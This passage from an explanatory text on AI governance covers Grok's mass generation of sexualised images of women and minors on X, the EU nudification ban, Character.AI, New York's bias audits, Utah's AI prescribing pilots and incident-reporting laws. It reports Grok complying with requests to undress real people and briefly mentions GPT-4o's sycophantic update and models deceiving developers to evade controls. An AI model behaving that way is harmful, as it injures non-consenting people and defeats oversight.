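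By 2023 pupils were making such images of each other. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, as well as the one in Almendralejo. Parents in Westfield organised meetings to demand a stronger response from the school, while the police struggled to investigate because they couldn't recover any of the images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a 2023 study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators.

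On 4 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a video setting called "Spicy". The next day, a journalist reported that it had given her topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first try, although she hadn't asked for nudity. Ten days after the release, 15 groups asked US authorities to investigate (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”*, 2025). The Spicy setting didn't yet work on photos that users uploaded, but the groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so would release "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

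Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X, the social network that xAI owns, had also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. These accounts come from former employees and other insiders, some anonymous, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions.

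### What happened on X

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

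Conger and colleagues at The New York Times, the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) all examined what the images showed.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
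| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexual positions, revealing clothing (including swimwear) or fluids meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of which 81% showed women |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this estimate on 101 such images in its sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Some of these images may not be illegal, since the Center's definition includes swimwear. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

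The three results don't include the number of real people who appeared in such images without their consent. But if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images of women showed a real person without her consent, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January 2026. A week later, it blocked requests to its Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit content still on the platform.

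Winters (2026) blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company" in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. The evidence that the harm was foreseeable is overwhelming. Purpose is harder to establish, because it isn't public who decided to extend the tools to strangers' photos or what they expected to happen. Musk blamed unexpected results on hacking of Grok's prompts, and said the company fixed such problems as soon as it found them. That doesn't fit the requests Conger and colleagues describe, which users made openly and in plain words. X blocked many of these requests within two weeks, so it could presumably have done so before launch.

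### How the EU came to ban nudification

The EU's Digital Services Act should have helped, because it requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. But none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in those reports whether it counts as part of X or as a related system. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026.

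The EU added its new ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes to a bill with a different purpose. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to cut the cost of complying with EU digital rules. After the Grok scandal, Parliament and member states agreed on 7 May 2026 to include the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423 for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The member states approved the bill on 29 June, and the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than seven years after DeepNude appeared.

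A new ban in the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Developers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

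Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new law or should have enforced the one it had. The ban adds to the existing law by covering nudification apps that are far too small to count as very large platforms, and a developer can't avoid it by leaving a product out of a report. But many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and lawyers may argue over whether these show "intimate parts". National authorities also have to find violations and act on them, and it is too early to know whether they will.

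### Character.AI and minors

A fourteen-year-old died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. A year earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered a similar companion app, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to minors. Character.AI had opened to the public in 2022, so it had a regulator's warning about a close competitor.

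The company announced new protections for minors in October 2024, as the boy's mother was suing it, and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 33 months after the Italian order. The two apps differed, and in early 2023 the company could reasonably have doubted that its users faced the same danger. That doubt was a reason to study how attached its teenage users were becoming, and to keep them off the service or limit their hours in the meantime.

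### Who pays for the harm and who benefits

When someone uses Grok to alter a photograph of a woman, she bears the harm, even though she may never have used Grok herself. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an *externality*. A company that considers only its own finances will do too little to prevent such harms, because it would pay for the safeguards while others would benefit.

xAI may even have gained from the scandal. Worldwide downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. X's head of product announced record engagement that month without mentioning the images. Musk was also promoting a new model, so the images can't take credit for all of the increase, but they evidently didn't drive users away.

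Competition makes companies less likely to prevent harms they foresee. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 subscribers to an image generator, and both block requests to undress people. One removes the block and takes 20,000 subscribers from the other, which then removes its own block and wins them back. Each company has 100,000 subscribers again, but both now produce fake nudes. Neither can restore its block alone without losing customers, but a law requiring both to block these requests would leave their market shares unchanged.

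Competition puts pressure on a company but does not determine what it does. Grok had long lagged behind ChatGPT in the app rankings, and Musk was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with it. OpenAI and Google were competing for the same users, yet they kept much stricter limits on images of real people.

### Staff who can't stop a launch

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. Safety staff at X struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. X's filters were also unsuitable because they detected child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known images, which wouldn't include one that Grok had just made.

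People had already warned of the harm, so a bigger team wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. Someone with the power to delay the release needed to act on the warnings. The same was true at OpenAI, which launched the GPT-4o update even though testers felt uneasy about it.

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The interviewees struggled to get attention from teams focused mainly on launching products, and found ethics hard to express in the metrics their companies used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Many had to persuade colleagues who were free to ignore them, and those who objected took a personal risk.

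### Systems that nobody tested

Some organisations don't know about a harm because they never tested for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

This ignorance is hard to excuse. Fraud investigations can be traumatic for the people under suspicion, and an agency that already has records of whom its model flagged can compare groups at relatively low cost. Amsterdam showed that a city could do it. The two admissions don't show that either organisation deliberately avoided the question, but agencies have an incentive to avoid it because they may have to hand over embarrassing test results. Amsterdam's tests gave journalists detailed evidence of bias.

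Testing in secret creates a similar problem for outsiders. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that is standard in the industry (Nolan, 2025). The company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, so nobody outside could tell what it had tested for.

Organisations also seldom have to answer for a harm afterwards. Richards and colleagues studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, where editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to an incident. Only about 3% of those reports were official, proactive statements from the developer or deployer. Responses were less common when a single known company had both built and deployed the system, although one might expect more accountability in such cases. These companies were involved in 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with any tagged response. Deepfakes by unknown people prompted the strongest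 demands for new laws, perhaps because victims had nobody to complain to. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the database isn't a representative sample and a company may have apologised privately.

### Codes of ethics

Professional bodies have long hoped that written principles would make people act on what they know. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has had a code of ethics for decades. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested its effect in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions at work, and asked what they would do. Only some participants saw the code first, and the two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any of the stories.

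Having people read a code once before a questionnaire is a weak test of it, and 168 participants are too few to detect a small effect. The experiment also didn't test what happens when an employer disciplines people who break the code, or when an engineer cites it to refuse an order. The result still suggests that telling people about principles changes little by itself. The 20 computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues already believed they should consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively.

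Critics use the term *ethics washing* for principles, boards and reports that make an organisation look responsible while it carries on as before. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Commission's expert group, of which he was a member. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. By his account, the group replaced them with a softer list of concerns in the final guidelines after pressure from members close to industry.

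The voluntary guidelines had diluted the idea of banning social scoring, but the AI Act later banned it, and the discussion in the expert group may have helped. Some ethics programmes are also more than ethics washing. Amsterdam, for example, kept its promise to stop if it couldn't rule out discrimination. To find out whether a company's principles matter, an outsider could ask for an example of a launch the company delayed or stopped because of them.

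### New York's bias audits

New York City's law on bias testing, Local Law 144, has been in force since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using the tool if the audit finds a large gap, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

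For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to candidates for 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. A company might have published nothing because it uses no such tool, because a manager has the final say, or because it is ignoring the law, and a candidate can't tell which. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor.

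In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. When the state's auditors made test complaints to the city's helpline, operators sent most of the calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

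A system based on complaints was unlikely to work here, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer used. Penalties start at no more than $500, so a large employer might reasonably prefer the risk of a fine to publishing evidence that its software favours men.

### Duties that have changed behaviour

Other regulators have had better results. In September 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information. The site has since introduced the checks. The case shows how a duty can work, although it isn't about AI. Anybody who opens the site can see whether it asks for proof of age, whereas outsiders couldn't see the violation in New York. Ofcom also looked for violations, which New York City barely did, and its fine was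 large enough to matter, while the city's were small. Five days after the fines, Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

X's limits on Grok are weaker evidence. The company tightened them after several governments had begun investigations, but victims and the press were also protesting. X had also left sexual images available in Grok's app. Richards and colleagues examined seven incidents in which a large technology company had harmed its own users and some response followed. In three, authorities held the company to account, including under existing trade and data laws. In the others, the company mostly made a statement or temporarily switched off a feature.

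### The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties

The package that banned nudification also delayed much of the AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and public benefits were due to start in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) describes the deal as weakening some of the rules for industry as well as delaying them.

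Parliament said the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty, and there is a good case for it. The technical standards meant to tell developers how to comply weren't ready, and the questionnaire for fundamental rights assessments is still a draft. Had the duties begun in August 2026, a small developer would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the law required, and perhaps redo the work once the standards came out. New York's experience supports this argument, because its law took effect with vague definitions and employers interpreted them as they liked. The Commission also wanted to save businesses money, and estimated that the whole omnibus would save them €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

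That figure leaves out any harm the delay may do to the people the duties were meant to protect. In the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027, the benefits office would wrongly stop about 133 claims. If a proper assessment would have led it to halve its mistakes, the delay leaves 67 people without money for six weeks each. The delay does not harm them if the office would only have filled in a form and changed nothing.

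The postponement also affects organisations deciding when to prepare. Many of the developers and deployers in the FRA interviews were waiting for guidance before assessing risks to fundamental rights. Organisations that prepared for August 2026 spent money sooner than their competitors had to, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline is postponed again.

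## Can harms be caught and limited after deployment?

In a *staged deployment*, an organisation first uses a system on a small scale, watches what happens, and expands only if the results are good enough. Suppose the benefits office tries its claims tool on 1,000 claims before using it on all 40,000. If the tool wrongly stops one payment in every hundred, about ten people lose their money for six weeks. If somebody notices that most of them have irregular earnings, the office can change the tool before using it on the other 39,000 claims. The office can then correct a bias that nobody predicted, but only if it looks for patterns and is able to stop the rollout, and the trial doesn't prevent the harm to the first ten people.

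### New technology as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thinks that anyone who introduces a new technology is experimenting on society, whether or not they call it that. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) considers technologies with so little operating experience that nobody can yet assess their benefits and risks properly. He asks under what conditions people may experiment with such a technology, rather than whether it is acceptable in general. He derives 16 conditions from the bioethical principles of justice, avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

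Several conditions are meant to contain harm. The people running the experiment should limit the risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and be able and willing to stop. To make sure they learn from the experiment, they should monitor its effects while protecting privacy, and settle who is responsible for what. They should run it only if there is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. A small start achieves little if nobody learns from it. If the office keeps no record of who had irregular earnings, it will limit the damage to ten people without finding out what caused it.

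Van de Poel would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body and a requirement that the people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. Vulnerable people should be excluded, get extra protection or gain particular benefits. Any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

### Taking part without agreeing

Medical researchers normally need each participant's consent, whereas a company can enrol millions of people by launching a product. Some of them never use it, like the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them. Van de Poel accepts that informed consent rarely works for a whole society. Nobody can inform people about dangers that are still unknown, and if everyone affected had a veto, one person could block something everyone else wanted.

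Collective approval is a weaker protection, because a majority can approve an experiment on a minority. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, advised the city to stop Smart Check, but the city continued it for more than a year. The recipients had some influence but no veto, and they couldn't realistically withdraw, since someone who needs welfare has to apply for it.

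The objection is therefore strongest against compulsory or essential services. It doesn't rule out all change at a benefits office, because the old procedure also harms people who didn't agree to it. But the office owes more to claimants who can't leave than a company owes to a volunteer. It could run the tool at first without acting on the results. Once it does act on them, it could keep paying claimants while it checks their claims.

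### Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its usual rules. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne, but only those applied to the skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give some medical history and upload photos of their face in different lighting. They check in every week, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

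*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages of physician review. The last column uses the rule of three to give the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors if physicians have found no serious errors by the end of the stage.

| Patients | What a physician does | Upper bound after no serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | About 3% |
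| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| All later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described the middle stage to KSL as "approximately" the next 500 patients. That would bring the total to about 600 and the bound to 0.5%.

A hundred clean cases are weak evidence of safety. The first hundred patients are fairly safe because a doctor checks each prescription before it is issued. When the doctor starts checking prescriptions only afterwards, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, since a doctor who spots a mistake two days later can usually tell the patient to stop using it. It would be much less tolerable for a drug that can cause serious bleeding within those two days.

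The bound also covers only errors that the physician can detect. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the AI and the doctor may both approve a cream that the patient is allergic to, and the mistake will surface at a weekly check-in, if at all. Fadul said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had serious errors, the bound would be 0.03%, but he gave KSL no error count, and prepared cases may be easier than photos that patients take themselves.

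The weekly sample is more likely to catch a sudden deterioration than a rare error. Suppose Nolla goes on to treat 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If the AI makes one serious error a week, the sample has a 10% chance of including it, so a physician would take about ten weeks on average to see one. If an update suddenly causes ten serious errors a week, the first sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one.

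### What Utah requires, and what it has learned

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), whose other parties are the department's licensing division and Nolla, meets several of van de Poel's conditions. The agreement expires after 12 months unless the parties extend it. Nolla must have an effective plan to monitor and reduce risks, and must not sell patients' data. Its terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Except where the specific exemptions apply, a patient who is physically harmed can still use any legal remedy against the company.

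Utah may immediately remove a participant that breaks the rules, but the state is not responsible for any resulting claims, according to a 2025 text of the law reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*. An injured patient would therefore depend on the company having the money to pay. The agreement requires Nolla to have adequate financial resources, which matters for a start-up charging $4.99.

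Patients choose whether to enrol in Utah's acne pilot, a choice Amsterdam's welfare applicants did not have. Doctors have been less willing to accept such pilots. In an earlier one, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter raising concerns that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had signed the day before. Zach Boyd, director of the state's AI office, says the office included board members in planning the acne pilot.

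Doctronic's stages are longer. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts them at 250 patients with review in real time and another 1,000 with review afterwards. The corresponding bounds are 1.2% and 0.24%. The longer stages make sense because a mistake with heart medicine is usually worse than one with acne cream.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. A newsletter from the law firm Hooper Lundy adds that the reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small sample and were supplied by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

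*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots in Utah that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state is already planning permanent rules, and published a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that under the draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed provider to evaluate the output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. The later stages of Nolla's pilot would not meet this requirement. The draft also leaves companies open to malpractice claims.

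### Monitoring, step by step

A deployer needs a routine for catching harms. The tenants' charity could begin by recording how many questions its chatbot answers, on which topics and with which version of the model. Without this data, it can't tell whether mistakes are increasing because the chatbot has got worse or because it is answering more questions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want reports of AI failures to include such data routinely.

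Reading a random sample of conversations is useful too, but not for rare problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.03% of messages to ChatGPT indicate heightened emotional attachment. Somebody who read 10,000 randomly chosen messages would find about three that do.

The charity also needs a way for people to complain and someone to read the complaints, because automated monitors miss a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. The complaints route should be open to outsiders, such as a landlord whom the chatbot wrongly accuses of breaking the law. It won't help a tenant who never learns that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

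*Drift* is a change in the questions people ask, or in the world, that makes a system less reliable. To check for it, a housing lawyer could mark 200 random answers each month. At the 5% error rate from the original tests, she would find about ten mistakes. The charity might investigate whenever she finds 17 or more, which would happen by chance in roughly one month in 42. If the true error rate doubled, she would find at least 17 in about four months in five. A smaller rise could take many months to detect.

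Sometimes the deployer causes the change. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component seems to have failed. They say evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its documents or its tools change. The charity should therefore record every change, including fixes, and retest whatever it affects.

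When something goes wrong, staff can find out why only if they kept the question, the answer, the version of the housing guide and a note of who approved the latest change. It also helps to record *near misses*, such as a wrong deadline that an adviser corrects before the tenant acts on it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no comparable system is in wide use for AI.

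*Rollback* means going back to an earlier version. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it still had it. The charity may have nothing to restore if its supplier has retired the previous model, so its fallback is the fixed-rules form and the telephone. It should decide beforehand which failures justify switching the chatbot off and who can do so outside working hours. Otherwise the chatbot may keep running while the person who notices the fault tries to reach a director.

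Rollback doesn't help a tenant who has already missed her deadline. *Redress* means putting things right for her as far as possible. The charity could search its records for others who got the same wrong answer, warn them, and pay a lawyer to ask the court for more time. Deployers don't always offer redress voluntarily. Pan and colleagues mention the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

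### Early signs on Reddit

People often describe the effects of a product in public before its maker acknowledges them. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (*Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, 2026) studied 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to find recurring themes instead of choosing them in advance, then had a language model label each post.

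Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two groups of users were mostly different. Of about 4,800 posts on either theme, only 364 were about both.

Dai and colleagues then asked how early a monitor could have raised the alarm. A simple daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. They instead used tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often somebody looks at the data. When they ran their method on the old posts in order, it detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024. The public didn't widely discuss GPT-4o's behaviour until April 2025, after the sycophantic update.

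With those six extra months, OpenAI might have started testing for emotional reliance before the update instead of after it. But Dai and colleagues designed the monitor when people already knew that attachment to chatbots mattered. Someone watching in October 2024 would have had to pick attachment out from dozens of other themes and decide that it was worth acting on.

Counting posts also measures discussion rather than harm, and about 20% of the therapy posts told a personal story of ChatGPT having a positive effect. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what seems new or upsetting to them. OpenAI introduced a memory feature at about the same time as GPT-4o, so the timing doesn't prove that the model caused the rise. An alert of this kind is a good reason to interview users or examine usage data, but on its own it doesn't justify withdrawing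 a product.

### Would real incidents have triggered the legal duties?

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) searched 480 cases from the AI Incident Database for signs of the monitoring, reporting and other safeguards that the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the voluntary NIST framework call for. It left out scams, malicious misuse and pure misinformation.

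In 77.1% of the cases, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on the market. Where the duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% of cases showed no sign of a report. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators discovered 95% of the incidents. Some kind of recall, suspension or removal took place in 57.5% of cases, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

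These percentages don't measure how often companies broke the law. The researchers used software to search for keywords in public reports, and a company may monitor its system without any journalist mentioning it. Many of the incidents also happened before the AI Act's duties applied, or outside the EU.

The study's most striking comparison is even weaker, because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring. This almost guaranteed a large gap between the 24 incidents that organisations discovered themselves, of which 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, and the others, of which 5.3% did. Organisations that find and fix a fault quietly may also never appear in the database.

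*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) worked through incidents to see when the law would require a report. It found that EU and California rules mostly require one only after harm has occurred. A developer might see that its model has helped someone with a chemical weapon but have no way to learn what that person did next. If the report has to wait until someone confirms the harm, it may come too late to help prevent it.

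The paper proposes requiring earlier reports when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. Some of these reports would concern dangers that never cause harm, but this seems reasonable when the alternative is to wait for deaths.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

All three laws mix up severity, urgency and type of developer in different ways. The table draws on Sidhu and colleagues and on Mengesha and colleagues' review. Its information on American penalties comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules in several places.

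| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Stolen or altered models that cause death or injury; catastrophic harm; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | Same definition as California |
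| Deadline | For high-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start | December 2027 for most high-risk systems; already applies to the general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | Varies with the breach | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

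The EU's reporting duty covers many ordinary harms, while the two American laws are meant for catastrophes. If the benefits office's tool unlawfully discriminated against a group of claimants, its provider might have to report it in the EU, but neither American law would cover the tool. The American laws probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's sycophantic update either, because it involved no stolen model, catastrophe or loss of control.

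The clause on deception is the main exception to the rule that harm must occur first. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts may depend on the wording. Nobody died or was injured, so the clause on loss of control wouldn't apply, and lawyers could argue for months about whether the models deceived OpenAI.

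Reporting a harm doesn't necessarily help others avoid it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that the two American laws don't require publication. Another charity using the same faulty model might never hear about the problem.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty places it examined had no reporting duty of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, have one under EU law, but the other eight had none.

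### Irreversible and unnoticed harms

Staged deployment reduces the number of people a faulty system harms, but it can't undo those harms. If a chatbot's bad advice leads one of the first 50 tenants to lose her home, the charity can compensate her, but she may never get the flat back. Where a single failure could kill someone, it makes sense to keep requiring a person's approval for much longer than the statistics on acne would justify.

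Very rare harms may go undetected at every stage. A reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 would probably not occur among Nolla's first 500 patients, or its first 5,000. Slow harms are also hard to catch, because a 12-month pilot is too short to show what happens to junior doctors who spend five years without treating simple cases.

Monitoring also tends to track effects on users and miss effects on other people. Suppose an AI system prescribed antibiotic creams too readily. Its patients' skin would clear up and the monthly reports would look excellent, but resistant bacteria could spread to people outside the pilot. To notice this, health officials would have to measure resistance in the wider population and connect it to the prescriptions.

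### The privacy cost of watching

The records that help staff trace a harm can cause another one. The charity's logs might contain a woman's questions about leaving a violent partner, and he could find out if someone leaked them. Deleting the logs after a week would protect her, but then the charity couldn't warn her if it discovered a month later that it had given her a wrong deadline.

Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with codes doesn't always prevent others from working out who the people are. Utah's agreement lets Nolla share individual patients' data with outside auditors only after removing identifying details. Removing these details is fairly easy for a list of prescriptions but very hard for photographs of faces, which an auditor would need to judge whether the AI had recognised the condition correctly.

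A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a short time and summary figures for longer, and to let users choose whether the charity may contact them. The people most afraid of a leak will often say no to contact, though they may most need a warning.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone. Once it lets people download the model, it can't recall the copies, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. DeepNude's developers quickly withdrew the app, but copies kept circulating. A developer that is unsure about a model can keep it on its own computers at first, let people use it online, and release a downloadable version later.

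An advantage of downloading a model is that the charity could keep the exact version it tested, and no supplier could suddenly replace it. The charity could also switch off its own chatbot at any time. Copies held by other people are harder to shut down if their owners want to keep using them.

### Users who depend on the system

Withdrawing a system can hurt people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts on a Reddit forum in about a week, several times the usual number. Of these, 1,332 expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o, or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of those also involved emotional support or attachment, and some described grief. OpenAI reported that emotional uses of this kind made up less than 2% of messages.

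These users weren't necessarily better off with GPT-4o, since someone can miss a chatbot that was keeping them from their friends. But withdrawing a model suddenly may still harm a person who talks to it every night, so the developer should give notice, let users save their conversations and help them find human support. If the model is dangerous, there may be no time for any of this. And if the developer delays to avoid upsetting people who already depend on the model, more people will come to depend on it in the meantime.

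## When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Some risk remains however carefully an organisation designs, tests and monitors an AI system, and somebody has to decide whether other people should bear it. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how large it is, who bears it, who benefits from the system, and what would happen without it.

In this invented example, a national agency decides 100,000 applications for disability benefit a year. Its caseworkers wrongly refuse 400 applicants, spread evenly across all groups. The agency could replace the caseworkers' decisions with one of two AI designs. Design A uses only the application form and would wrongly refuse 200 people, also spread evenly. Design B also reads medical records, which makes it very accurate for most people, but it often misreads the records of the 5,000 applicants treated abroad. It would wrongly refuse 150 people, 120 of them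 from that group.

| | All 100,000 applicants | The 5,000 treated abroad | The other 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 (0.4%) | 20 (0.4%) | 380 (0.4%) |
| Design A | 200 (0.2%) | 10 (0.2%) | 190 (0.2%) |
| Design B | 150 (0.15%) | 120 (2.4%) | 30 (0.03%) |

The percentages are wrongful refusals as a share of all applicants in the group, one of several fairness measures the agency could use. Design A halves everybody's risk, while Design B nearly eliminates it for most people but makes it six times higher for those treated abroad.

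### Least expected harm

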